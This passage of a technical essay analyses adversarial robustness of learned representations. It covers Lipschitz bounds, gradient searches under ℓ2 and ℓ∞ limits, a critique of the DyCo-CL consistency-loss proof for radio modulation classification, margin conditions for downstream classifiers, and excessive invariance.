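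The ripple also shows that the penalty can be very small while the local Lipschitz constant is large. The large constant is harmless here because a later classifier receives almost the same vector whatever the attacker does within the radius. The step, by contrast, is dangerous to a later classifier, even though it can't be detected from the Jacobian at the clean input. In both cases, displacement describes the effect of an attack on this input better than the Jacobian's norm does.

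However, a gradient-based search may miss the step. If PGD starts within 0.05 of the clean input, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. It therefore measures zero displacement, and training does nothing to reduce the step.

Let D be the true largest displacement within the radius. The ratio D/ε can never exceed the local Lipschitz constant L, so a large penalty proves that L is large. However, L can still be large when the penalty is small. Any two points within the radius have representations at most 2D apart, since each is at most D from the clean representation, so the ratio in the definition of L is at most 2D/d for two points a distance d apart. This limit is useful when d is close to ε, but it grows without bound as the two points approach each other. The penalty therefore controls changes over distances comparable to the radius, but not the rate of change over much shorter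 distances.

A penalty aimed at the Lipschitz constant would divide the displacement by the size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) proposes such a penalty and relates it to the fixed-radius version used in virtual adversarial training. The two are equivalent, apart from a constant factor, if the ratio is always largest at the full radius. Neither the ripple nor the step meets this condition. The ratio for the ripple approaches its maximum of 10 as the perturbation shrinks to zero, while for the step it peaks at 0.051, about halfway to the full radius.

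Terjék varies the radius at random during training so that the penalty acts at different scales. He applied it mainly to the critic of an image generator, a network that scores images as real or generated and should have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On CIFAR-10, the critic's gradient norm settled at about 5. So even a heavily weighted penalty on the ratio itself limited the slope without bringing it down to the target.

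Measuring the local Lipschitz constant requires other methods because the constant depends on the Jacobian throughout the neighbourhood, not only at the clean input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They instead compute guaranteed upper bounds for feedforward networks. As the neighbourhood shrinks, these bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at its centre, consistent with the small-radius result. Sampling Jacobians at chosen points gives no such guarantee because it can miss the point where the Jacobian's norm is largest.

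### Random and worst-case directions

Some methods replace the search with random noise, which takes less compute but measures the average displacement rather than the largest. For a perturbation of length ε in a random direction, the average squared displacement is approximately ε²‖J‖_F²/n, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of J and n is the number of input coordinates. This follows from an identity used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). If every coordinate of r is +1 or −1 at random, the average of ‖Jr‖² is ‖J‖_F². Such an r has squared length n, so rescaling it to length ε multiplies the average by ε²/n.

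In the earlier example of an encoder with 256 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 255 of 1, the squared Frobenius norm is 100 + 255 = 355. The average squared displacement in a random direction is therefore (355/256)ε², or about 1.39ε². In the worst direction it is 100ε², about 72 times as much.

Reducing all 255 small singular values to zero would cut the noise penalty by 72% but leave the worst direction unchanged. Reducing the large one from 10 to 1 would cut the penalty by only 28%, although it would make the worst squared displacement 100 times smaller. Minimising the noise penalty therefore strongly favours reducing sensitivity in directions that an attacker would not choose.

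*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) argues that a loss on Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and ultimately the Lipschitz constant, because the Frobenius and spectral norms bound each other up to a factor that depends on the dimension. The spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, so driving the Frobenius norm close to zero would also remove sensitivity in the worst direction. But training stops well short of zero, and with thousands of input dimensions the Frobenius norm can fall substantially while the spectral norm stays the same. Bounding the local Lipschitz constant also requires a bound on the Jacobian throughout the neighbourhood, whereas the noise loss constrains only an average around the training points.

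For classifiers, the gap between random and worst-case directions grows with the input dimension n. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures robustness to random noise as the shortest step along a random direction that changes the predicted label, and compares it with the shortest such step in any direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds that, to change a linear classifier's label, Gaussian noise must typically be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor on the order of √n, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A linear classifier with two classes is the extreme case because it responds to only one direction. If all singular values were equal, random and worst-case perturbations would do the same damage.

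Kreyssig and Woodland saw a gap of this kind in a trained network. One power iteration raised the cosine loss to as much as 10,000 times its value in the random starting direction. Each input has 6,390 numbers, 30 for each of the 213 moments in a window of speech. Under the linear approximation, the worst loss could therefore be at most 6,390 times the average over random directions. The reported maximum is higher, but the loss in a single random direction can be well below that average, so the figure is plausible for a network with a few very sensitive directions.

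Terjék's results show that searching for adversarial pairs makes a practical difference. Earlier researchers had penalised the Lipschitz ratio on randomly chosen pairs of inputs, which worked on toy data but did considerably worse on CIFAR-10. Terjék attributes this to the ratios of random pairs being far below the maximum. With adversarially chosen pairs, training with the same type of penalty was stable and gave competitive image quality.

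### Attacks under an ℓ∞ limit

Most of the robustness results for images use an ℓ∞ limit, for which the spectral norm is the wrong measure. For a small radius ε, the largest displacement is ε times the (∞, 2) operator norm of the encoder's Jacobian J, which is the greatest Euclidean length of Jv when no coordinate of v exceeds 1 in absolute value. The maximum lies at a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations, which has 2³⁰⁷² corners for a CIFAR-10 image.

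Computing this norm exactly is NP-hard. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) proves this for operator norms with an ℓ∞ limit on the input, and *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) reports the same whenever the input norm has a higher index than the output norm. Efficient algorithms can approximate the norm to within a constant factor in a range of cases that includes this one (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, 2018), but PGD has no such guarantee.

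PGD can fail even on a two-dimensional encoder with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.1, 0.1), which gives a displacement of 0.57. If the search starts at (0.05, −0.05), the gradient points along (1, −1), so PGD moves to the corner (0.1, −0.1) and stays there, with a displacement of only 0.28. This happens for 20% of random starts in the square. Under an ℓ2 limit, power iteration on the same encoder fails only if it starts exactly perpendicular to the worst direction, which has probability zero. Running PGD from several random starts reduces the problem here, but does not guarantee finding the worst perturbation in thousands of dimensions.

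Under the linear approximation, the spectral norm still loosely bounds how far a perturbation can move the representation. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so the largest displacement is between 0.031 and 1.74 times the spectral norm.

Where it falls in this range depends on how the encoder uses the pixels. If a raw encoder has one output and a spectral norm of 10, the attacker can move the output by at most 0.31 when it depends on a single pixel value, but by up to 17.4 when it depends equally on all 3,072 values, because many tiny changes add up. A penalty on the spectral norm is the same in both cases, whereas an ℓ∞ search finds a larger change in the second. Roth and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the (∞, 2) norm, and again found robustness similar to that from adversarial training under the matching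 ℓ∞ limit.

### From training inputs to all inputs

The training loss averages the penalty over the training set, but a Lipschitz bound must hold for every pair of inputs in a region. Even if the largest displacement averages 0.05 across the training inputs, up to 5% of them could have a displacement of 1.

For new inputs, the penalty gives a guarantee only very close to the training data. Suppose a new input lies a distance of ε/2 from a training input whose largest displacement is D. Any perturbation of up to ε/2 then keeps the new input within the radius the penalty covers, so its representation can move by at most 2D. But two different photographs usually differ by far more than an adversarial radius. For an ordinary test image, stability depends on whether the encoder generalises from the training images, which cannot be determined from the inequalities in this section.

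Roth and colleagues give some evidence that the effect generalises, at least in classifiers. They measured how many ReLU units keep their state when noise changes the input. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the linear regions around test images larger, but neither had any effect around points chosen uniformly from the whole input space, which look nothing like photographs.

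A bound at every input would remove the dependence on generalisation, but it can be stricter than robustness requires. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant within each class, with sharp transitions in the empty space between classes. Those transitions would make its global Lipschitz constant large, even though no small perturbation of a real image could change its prediction.

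## Does the published proof cover the algorithm that is used?

Zhao and colleagues presented DyCo-CL at ICML 2026 with a theorem that its consistency loss minimises the encoder's expected squared local Lipschitz constant. Their proof covers a simpler procedure than the one they run. It makes three assumptions that DyCo-CL's algorithm does not meet: the search finds the perturbation with the largest displacement, the weight update follows the full gradient of the loss, and the loss acts on the representation that later tasks use.

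### The algorithm and the theorem

DyCo-CL has to recognise a radio signal's modulation type, the way the signal carries its data, from very few labelled examples. In RML2016.10a, a standard dataset for this task, each signal consists of 256 numbers. Pre-training uses no labels and repeats these steps:

1. Make a mildly altered copy of the signal, for example by rotating its phase, shifting it in time or adding weak noise.
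2. Search for a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3. Start in a random direction, take one power iteration towards the direction that most changes the signal's similarities to a set of keys, and rescale the result. The keys are vectors from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.
3. Compute the contrastive loss on the perturbed signal and the mildly altered copy.
4. Add 0.6 times the cosine loss between the projection head's outputs for the clean and perturbed signals, with a stop-gradient on the clean one.
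5. Update the encoder, then its slow copy.

A second network then combines the learned features with hand-designed features of the signal, and learns to classify from the labelled examples.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem states that, as the radius ε tends to zero, minimising the cosine loss in step 4 is equivalent to minimising the average of K(x)², where K(x) is the local Lipschitz constant with one point fixed at x. As the radius shrinks, K(x) tends to the spectral norm of the Jacobian J. The proof replaces the cosine loss with half the squared distance, and replaces the search for the largest change in similarities with a search for the largest displacement. The small-radius calculation from the previous section then turns the loss into a penalty on the squared spectral norm.

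The cosine identity and the small-radius calculation are both correct. However, showing that the two minimisation problems are equivalent is a weak result here, because a collapsed encoder solves both. Training minimises the sum of the contrastive and consistency losses, so it matters whether the consistency loss changes the weights as a spectral-norm penalty would.

The analysis of the proof below is original, not a published result.

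### The search maximises a different quantity

Let q be the signal's vector and kᵢ the keys. A softmax turns the similarities q·kᵢ/τ into probabilities Pᵢ. DyCo-CL searches for the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between the probabilities for the clean and the perturbed signal.

A small perturbation r moves q by about Jr, so each similarity changes by kᵢ·Jr/τ. If all the similarities rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Only differences between the changes count, and to second order the KL divergence is half their variance:

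KL ≈ (1/2τ²) rᵀJᵀMJr, where M = Σᵢ Pᵢ(kᵢ − k̄)(kᵢ − k̄)ᵀ

M is the probability-weighted covariance matrix of the keys, and k̄ is their weighted mean. The worst direction for KL is therefore the leading eigenvector of JᵀMJ, while the worst direction for displacement is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ.

Zhao and colleagues replace the Fisher information matrix with JᵀJ. They argue that the two are proportional because the representation acts as the natural parameter of the distribution. But the Fisher matrix of such a distribution includes the covariance of whatever the natural parameter multiplies. Here it multiplies the keys, so their premise leads to JᵀMJ, where M is the covariance of the keys.

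Suppose J = diag(2, 1) and M = diag(0.1, 1), where the two output coordinates are directions along the surface of the hypersphere. Then JᵀJ = diag(4, 1), so the largest squared displacement is 4ε², which comes from perturbing the first input. But JᵀMJ = diag(0.4, 1), so the KL search perturbs the second input, which gives a squared displacement of ε², a quarter of the maximum. A random perturbation of the same length would give a larger squared displacement on average, 2.5ε².

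The two searches agree in several cases:

- **The keys vary equally in every direction in which the representation can move.** M then acts as a constant multiple of the identity. This is approximately true if the keys spread evenly over the hypersphere and the temperature is high enough to give them all similar weight.
- **The encoder responds to only one input direction.** Both searches must then find it, provided the movement it causes changes the similarities at all.
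- **One singular value is much larger than the others, and the keys vary enough in the direction of its output.** If J in the example were diag(4, 1), JᵀMJ would be diag(1.6, 1), and both searches would pick the first input.

More generally, the KL search achieves at least m/m′ of the largest squared displacement, where m and m′ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M over the directions in which the representation can move. This guarantee disappears when m is zero. At a low temperature, for instance, two keys may receive almost all the probability. M then has only one substantial eigenvalue, along the line between these keys, and the search gives almost no weight to movement at right angles to that line.

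### What stop-gradient changes

Treating the clean vector as a constant changes the weight update but not the value of the loss. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) expands the value of a consistency loss under small random noise and obtains a penalty on the Jacobian. That expansion gives the weight update only if the gradient passes through both outputs.

Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the clean representation with respect to the weights. For a small perturbation,

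f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + Jr + c

where c is the second-order change caused by the encoder's curvature. With half the squared distance as the loss, stop-gradient gives the weight gradient

G(x + r)ᵀ(f(x + r) − f(x))

Expanding this in r gives three terms up to order ε²:

| Term | Size | Effect of replacing r with −r |
|---|---|---|
| GᵀJr | ε | Changes sign |
| Gradient of ½‖Jr‖² | ε² | None |
| Gᵀc | ε² | None |

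The intended term is the gradient of ½‖Jr‖², which lowers the encoder's sensitivity along r. Without stop-gradient, it would be the only term of this order, because the gradient through the clean output would cancel both GᵀJr and Gᵀc.

The term GᵀJr is the largest when ε is small, but it cancels on average if r and −r are equally likely. They are almost equally likely in DyCo-CL, because the search for r starts in a random direction and perturbs the signal by 10⁻⁶, and at that distance reversing the starting direction reverses r. A large part of the term can still remain in a single update, since each signal in a batch contributes only one of the two signs.

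A more exact search could prevent the cancellation. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that, for a two-class linear classifier, the KL divergences at the two opposite worst perturbations differ by order ε³, with the larger on the side towards the decision boundary. A search that found the true maximum would therefore return the same sign every time, and the first-order term would remain.

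Consistency models, a type of image generator, similarly learn to give matching outputs at neighbouring noise levels, also with a stop-gradient on one side. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the leading term of their weight gradient is first order in the step between noise levels. This term does not cancel in these models because the step is always in the same direction.

The curvature term Gᵀc remains after averaging over both signs. It moves both the clean and perturbed representations, and it can increase sensitivity because the same weights determine the encoder's output and its slope.

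For example, let an encoder have one weight w and map an input x to a point on the unit circle, at the angle w(1 + x) + x². At the clean input x = 0, the slope is w. The average displacement for small perturbations is smallest when w = 0. With stop-gradient, however, the average gradient is approximately

wε² + ε²

The first part is the intended term and the second comes from curvature. Their sum is zero at w = −1, so training that starts at a slope of zero moves to a slope of −1 and makes the encoder more sensitive.

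The same example shows how noisy single updates can be. At w = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the gradient is about 0.12 for one sign of r and −0.08 for the other. The average is 0.02, twice the intended value of 0.01.

How much this matters in a trained network depends on the size of the curvature term, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. They use stop-gradient to hold the clean vector fixed as the target for the perturbed one. Miyato and colleagues also hold the clean prediction constant in virtual adversarial training, so a similar expansion applies to their method.

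### What the projection head can hide

The consistency loss compares outputs of the projection head, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that it keeps the encoder itself stable. The Jacobian of the projected output is the head's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's, so the product can be small even when the encoder's Jacobian is large.

Suppose the encoder maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 10x₂), and the head multiplies the second coordinate by 0.01. Before the final scaling to length one, the projected output is (x₁, 0.1x₂).

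| Perturbation | Movement of the encoder's features | Movement of the projected output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1 | 0.01 |

A search on the projected output picks the first perturbation, although the second moves the encoder's features ten times as far. A classifier built on those features could rely on the second coordinate, which would make it very easy to fool.

Training can produce such a head, because reducing the head's weight on an unstable coordinate lowers the penalty without changing the encoder. The contrastive loss discourages this only if the coordinate helps distinguish signals. A small penalty would limit the encoder's sensitivity if the head never shrank any direction by more than a known factor, but a head with fewer outputs than inputs must ignore some directions.

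DyCo-CL's final classifier also receives hand-designed features that bypass the encoder, including the spectrum of the signal's fourth power and a measure of its amplitude. An attacker can change these features directly, and the consistency loss does nothing to stabilise them.

Zhao and colleagues separately argue that the encoder's architecture limits its Lipschitz constant. The encoder divides each signal into short windows and applies self-attention to each window separately, computing weighted averages of the vectors in that window. The layer's Lipschitz constant therefore equals that of a single window, however long the signal is. But they assume that the constant for one window is finite.

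Attention need not have a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a window contains three numbers, 0, a and −a, and attention uses them unchanged as queries, keys and values. The output for the first number then changes at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3 as that number begins to move away from zero. This rate is 67 at a = 10 and grows without limit as a increases. A finite bound therefore requires a limit on the size of the inputs, and the proof does not include one.

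### Few-shot accuracy

The main experiments test how well DyCo-CL classifies signals with very few labels. The RML2016.10a dataset has 11 modulation types at 20 signal-to-noise ratios. In the one-shot test, the classifier gets one labelled signal for each combination of type and ratio, or 220 in all. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

DyCo-CL reached 43.84%, which is 6.27 percentage points above the best earlier method in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues then changed one setting at a time:

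| Version | One-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default: λ = 0.6, radius 0.3, one power iteration | 43.84% |
| No adversarial perturbation or consistency loss | 34.94% |
| λ = 0, with the perturbation still in the contrastive loss | 38.38% |
| Radius 0.1 | 43.70% |
| Radius 0.2 | 43.05% |
| Radius 0.4 | 41.34% |
| Radius 0.5 | 40.95% |
| Two power iterations | 41.71% |
| Five power iterations | 40.82% |

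Using the perturbed signal in the contrastive loss accounts for 3.44 points of the gain, and the consistency loss adds another 5.46. Other parts of the system matter about as much. Replacing the encoder with a standard ResNet18 lowered performance by 4.39 points, and joining the hand-designed and learned features directly, instead of using the fusion network, lowered it by 5.52.

The figure of 5.46 may be too high. Accuracy was 41.78% at λ = 0.5, 43.84% at 0.6, 41.04% at 0.7 and 42.44% at 0.8. This irregular pattern suggests that accuracy varies by a point or two between runs by chance, and Zhao and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. Average accuracy for λ from 0.3 to 0.9, excluding the default, is 41.6%, only 3.2 points above the result at λ = 0.

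Varying the radius ε roughly tests the theory. In the small-radius limit, the strength of the penalty is proportional to λε², so reducing the radius from 0.3 to 0.1 should weaken it as much as reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.067. Accuracy at λ = 0.1 was 38.43%, almost the same as with no consistency loss. Reducing the radius to 0.1 should therefore also have removed most of the benefit, but accuracy at that radius was 43.70%.

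This test is confounded because changing the radius also changes the perturbed signal in the contrastive loss, where a weaker perturbation might help. The displacement might also grow more slowly than the radius, in which case the small-radius formula does not describe training at 0.3. Either way, the results do not fit the simple explanation that accuracy rises because the loss penalises the squared spectral norm with strength λε².

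Whether a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3 is small depends on the length of the signal. It has 9% of the signal's energy if the signal has length 1, but only 0.09% if the signal has length 10. For comparison, the random noise in the mild augmentations has an ℓ2 length of roughly 0.11 to 0.45.

### Why did more power iterations lower accuracy?

The theorem assumes that the search finds the worst perturbation. More power iterations should come closer to it, yet accuracy fell by 2.13 points with two iterations and by 3.02 with five. Training also took 1.19 and 1.38 times as long, respectively.

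Zhao and colleagues call this an "Over-Adversarial Effect". They argue that a more thorough search produces perturbations that cross the boundary between modulation types, so the loss forces signals of different types to have the same representation. The lower accuracy at radii of 0.4 and 0.5 is consistent with this, since larger perturbations should cross more boundaries. But additional iterations change the direction of the perturbation, not its length. Repeating the comparison at a radius of 0.1 would help test the explanation, because far fewer signals should cross a boundary at that radius.

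The theorem concerns sensitivity, so the fall in accuracy does not contradict it, but the fall does conflict with the wider argument for the method. Zhao and colleagues also cite a bound in which a smaller Jacobian norm limits errors on new signals, and they attribute the few-shot gain to this effect. If that explanation is right, a search that measures the norm more accurately should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it.

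Two other explanations are possible:

- **The iterations converge to the wrong direction.** In the example with J = diag(2, 1), a start halfway between the two inputs has a squared displacement of 2.5ε². One iteration of the KL search reduces it to 1.41ε² and two reduce it to 1.07ε². The KL divergence rises each time, but the perturbation becomes a worse test of displacement.
- **The perturbations become less varied.** One iteration from a random start leaves some randomness in the direction. Further iterations bring different starts to the same line, so the encoder trains on fewer kinds of perturbation.

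Miyato and colleagues saw no such effect in virtual adversarial training. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They attributed this to a single dominant direction, but warned that other data or models might not have one.

If the differences in DyCo-CL are real, the search had not converged after one iteration, and the best result comes from a search that does not reach the maximum in the theorem. If the differences are due to chance, they do not support the "Over-Adversarial Effect" either.

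### Noise tolerance and adversarial robustness

Zhao and colleagues report no adversarial attack on the trained model, so their results do not show that it resists an attacker. Their tests measure few-shot accuracy and how it varies with channel noise, which they describe as robustness. In the one-shot test, DyCo-CL beat the best earlier method by 7.7 points at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, where the signal has ten times the power of the noise. On RML2018.01a, a larger dataset with 24 modulation types, it led by 7.54 points at ratios above 6 dB, with ten labelled signals per combination.

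A model can tolerate strong random noise and still fail under a much weaker adversarial perturbation, because random noise mostly misses the directions the model is sensitive to. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) found that adversarial perturbations fooled a classifier trained on RML2016.10a with much less energy than Gaussian noise needed.

An attack test on the same kind of data is feasible. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, gave the attacker full access to the classifier and set the ℓ2 radius separately for each signal. In their strongest test, the perturbation had one tenth of the power of the noise already in the signal, which was less than 1% of the signal's total energy. Under PGD, a normally trained transformer classified about 37%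 of signals correctly, compared with about 63% for one they had trained to resist attacks.

In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a network that cleans each signal before classification, using several attacks on RML2018.01a signals at 10 dB. Accuracy was 70.0% on unattacked signals and 42.3% under PGD at the lowest attack strength they tested. At the same strength, it was 46.7% under AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks meant to expose false claims of robustness. A stronger attack should not leave accuracy higher, so the ten iterations they allowed may have been too few.

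A similar test of DyCo-CL would need to attack the whole classifier, including the hand-designed features and the three classification heads whose outputs it combines. Attacking only the pre-trained encoder would miss perturbations that work mainly through the fourth-power spectrum.

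## When does a stable representation give a stable and correct prediction?

The consistency loss limits how far the representation moves, but an attacker wants to change the label that a later classifier gives. Whether a given movement changes the label depends on how close the representation is to the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the label is guaranteed to stay the same if the representation moves less than its distance to the nearest decision boundary. This doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, because the classifier may have been wrong from the start, or the perturbation may have changed what the image shows.

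### The margin condition

A linear classifier gives each class a score w·z + b, where z is the representation, w is the weight vector of the class and b is a constant. It chooses the class with the highest score. Let y be the chosen class and j any other class. The score gap between them is:

m = (w_y − w_j)·z + b_y − b_j

If a perturbation moves the representation by a vector d, the gap becomes m + (w_y − w_j)·d. The most damaging d of a given length points directly against w_y − w_j, and lowers the gap by ‖w_y − w_j‖ × ‖d‖. Class j therefore cannot overtake class y while

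‖d‖ < m / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The right-hand side is the distance from z to the boundary between the two classes. The smallest such distance over all other classes is the classifier's tolerance for that input. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a linear classifier's prediction does not change if the largest displacement is below this tolerance.

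Multiplying all the weights and constants by the same factor changes nothing, because the gap and the length of w_y − w_j grow together.

### A zero-shot example

In zero-shot classification, CLIP uses the vectors of written class descriptions as its weight vectors, so it needs no labelled images. Suppose all vectors have length one, and an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the description of one class and 0.25 with that of another. The two descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other.

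1. The score gap is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05.
2. The distance between the text vectors is √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.632.
3. The tolerance is 0.05/0.632 = 0.079, which is a turn of about 4.5 degrees.
4. Half the square of 0.079 is 0.003, so the label is safe if the cosine loss for this image stays below about 0.003.

A cosine loss of 0.01 corresponds to a displacement of 0.141, nearly twice the tolerance, so it does not guarantee that this image's prediction stays the same. For that guarantee to hold at this loss, the image would need a score gap of more than 0.089.

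The prediction can sometimes switch more easily to a lower-scoring class than to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a third class has a similarity of 0.22 with the image, and its text vector has a cosine of 0.3 with that of the chosen class. The gap in similarity is now 0.08, but the text vectors are 1.18 apart, so the tolerance falls to 0.068.

The condition assumes that the representation moves in the worst direction, which the encoder may never produce. With only the first two classes, a displacement of 0.141 changes the prediction only if its component straight towards the boundary is at least about 56% of its length. An image can therefore fail the condition and still keep its label under every attack.

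### Displacement relative to class separation

Nern and colleagues checked the condition on encoders that other researchers had trained with labels to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it for a new task, either CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes) or Intel Image (photographs of scenery).

| Encoder's training data | New task | Average largest displacement | Images that meet the condition | Robust accuracy |
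|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack on the classifier. But many others did too, so the condition identifies only some of the robust images. The condition is also only as reliable as the attack that Nern and colleagues used to measure displacement.

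Displacement alone does not predict robustness well. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the average displacement is twice as large on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet robust accuracy is 14 percentage points higher on Fashion-MNIST. This is presumably because the clothing classes are further apart in that encoder's representation.

The table also shows that stability depends on the data. The ImageNet encoder had an average displacement of 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to ImageNet's size. A low consistency loss on the training images therefore does not guarantee a low one on a different kind of image.

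A constant encoder is perfectly stable but does not separate the classes at all. It meets the margin condition for every image, but with ten equally common classes, a classifier built on it is 10% accurate with or without an attack.

An encoder can also lower its consistency loss by adding the same large vector to all its raw features. Suppose two classes have raw features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a perturbation moves the first to (1, 0.1, 0). The table shows the effect of adding (0, 0, 10) to every vector before scaling it to length one.

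| Quantity after scaling | Without the added vector | With the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Cosine loss | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Distance between the classes | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| Displacement divided by distance | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The cosine loss falls a hundredfold, but the distance between the classes shrinks by the same factor as the displacement, so a linear classifier trained on the new vectors would be no more robust than before.

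### What prevents collapse

The consistency loss rewards both the constant encoder and the added vector, so some other part of the training has to make them costly.

In contrastive training, the negatives do this. In the example above, the added vector raises the cosine between the two classes from 0 to 0.99. With one negative and a temperature of 0.07, the InfoNCE loss then rises from almost zero to 0.62, close to the 0.69 it reaches when the two classes' vectors coincide.

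Complete collapse gives the lowest total loss only when the weight λ is very large. With 255 negatives, a collapsed encoder has an InfoNCE loss of log 256, or about 5.5. If a useful encoder has a contrastive loss of 2 and an average consistency loss of 0.1, the collapsed encoder has a lower total loss only when λ exceeds about 35. Classes can start to crowd together at much smaller values of λ.

Wang and Isola tested a similar balance on STL-10, a set of small photographs. They replaced the contrastive loss with two terms, one for the alignment of positive pairs and one for an even spread over the hypersphere. The representations stayed fairly good as long as the alignment weight was less than about four times the spread weight. When the alignment weight was much higher, the encoder gave every input the same vector.

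They also fine-tuned an encoder that they had trained with a poorly chosen temperature. Improving only alignment worsened the spread of the representations and lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier, and accuracy also fell when they improved the spread at the expense of alignment. Improving both raised accuracy steadily. These experiments used ordinary augmentations such as random crops, so the ratio of four does not carry over directly to adversarial perturbations.

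Representations can be spread evenly over the hypersphere without separating the classes. An encoder could send each photograph to a random point and send every perturbed copy within the allowed radius to the same point. Displacement would be zero and the spread even, but the classes would be mixed. Contrastive learning separates classes only to the extent that augmented views of different images from the same class resemble each other, or that the network treats similar images alike.

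A frozen reference encoder, such as the original CLIP in the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, prevents collapse more directly, because a constant encoder cannot match reference vectors that differ from image to image.

With this reference, the margin condition has a simple version. The new encoder gives the original model's answer under attack if the distance between its perturbed vector and the original clean vector is below the original tolerance. For the zero-shot image above, that distance would have to be below 0.079. The distance includes both the change that fine-tuning makes to the clean vector and the change that the attack makes. If the original model's answer is wrong, meeting the condition preserves the mistake.

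Labels also help prevent a constant encoder. With ten equally common classes, such an encoder cannot get a classification loss below log 10, or about 2.3, so reducing the loss further requires separating the classes.

Liu and colleagues use reconstruction instead. They train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to clean images before a frozen model classifies them. The auto-encoder could not rebuild different images if it compressed them all to the same vector. But reconstruction alone provides no robustness. They point out that an auto-encoder that copies its input rebuilds clean images perfectly and leaves every adversarial perturbation in place.

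### When the true class should change

The consistency loss treats every perturbation within the radius as irrelevant to the image's meaning. If one of them turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 and the margin condition holds for the 3, the stability guarantee forces the classifier to label the changed image incorrectly as a 3.

Jacobsen and colleagues studied this failure, called excessive invariance, in 2019. They looked for changes of any size to an input that alter its true class but leave an intermediate layer's output unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues limited the size of the change and tested robust classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.

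An automated method changed some of the digits by moving each towards a similar one from another class, and one of the researchers edited others by hand. Forty people labelled the resulting images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically changed images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

One model was mathematically proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of the test images under any perturbation of that size, but it agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied after the perturbation.

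Tramèr and colleagues also trained models at radii from 0 to 0.4. Models trained at larger radii agreed with people less often about the changed digits. Even models trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an undefended model.

A radius of 0.4 is more than ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, but the problem also occurs at the smaller radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran AutoAttack against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of about 74%. From a small human study, they estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked images. People's accuracy therefore levelled off near 90%. A model that scored well above this against the original labels would probably be ignoring changes that people can see.

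The evidence is more favourable for representations than for labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues (2019), who found it hard to make a robust model give nearly the same output scores to two images of different classes. Other researchers had found that such pairs were common in ordinary models. Adversarial training may therefore reduce invariance to large changes while increasing it within the training radius.

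A smaller radius helps only partly, because the smallest change that alters the class varies from image to image. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, but random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

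Two remedies have had some success in classifiers:

- Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.
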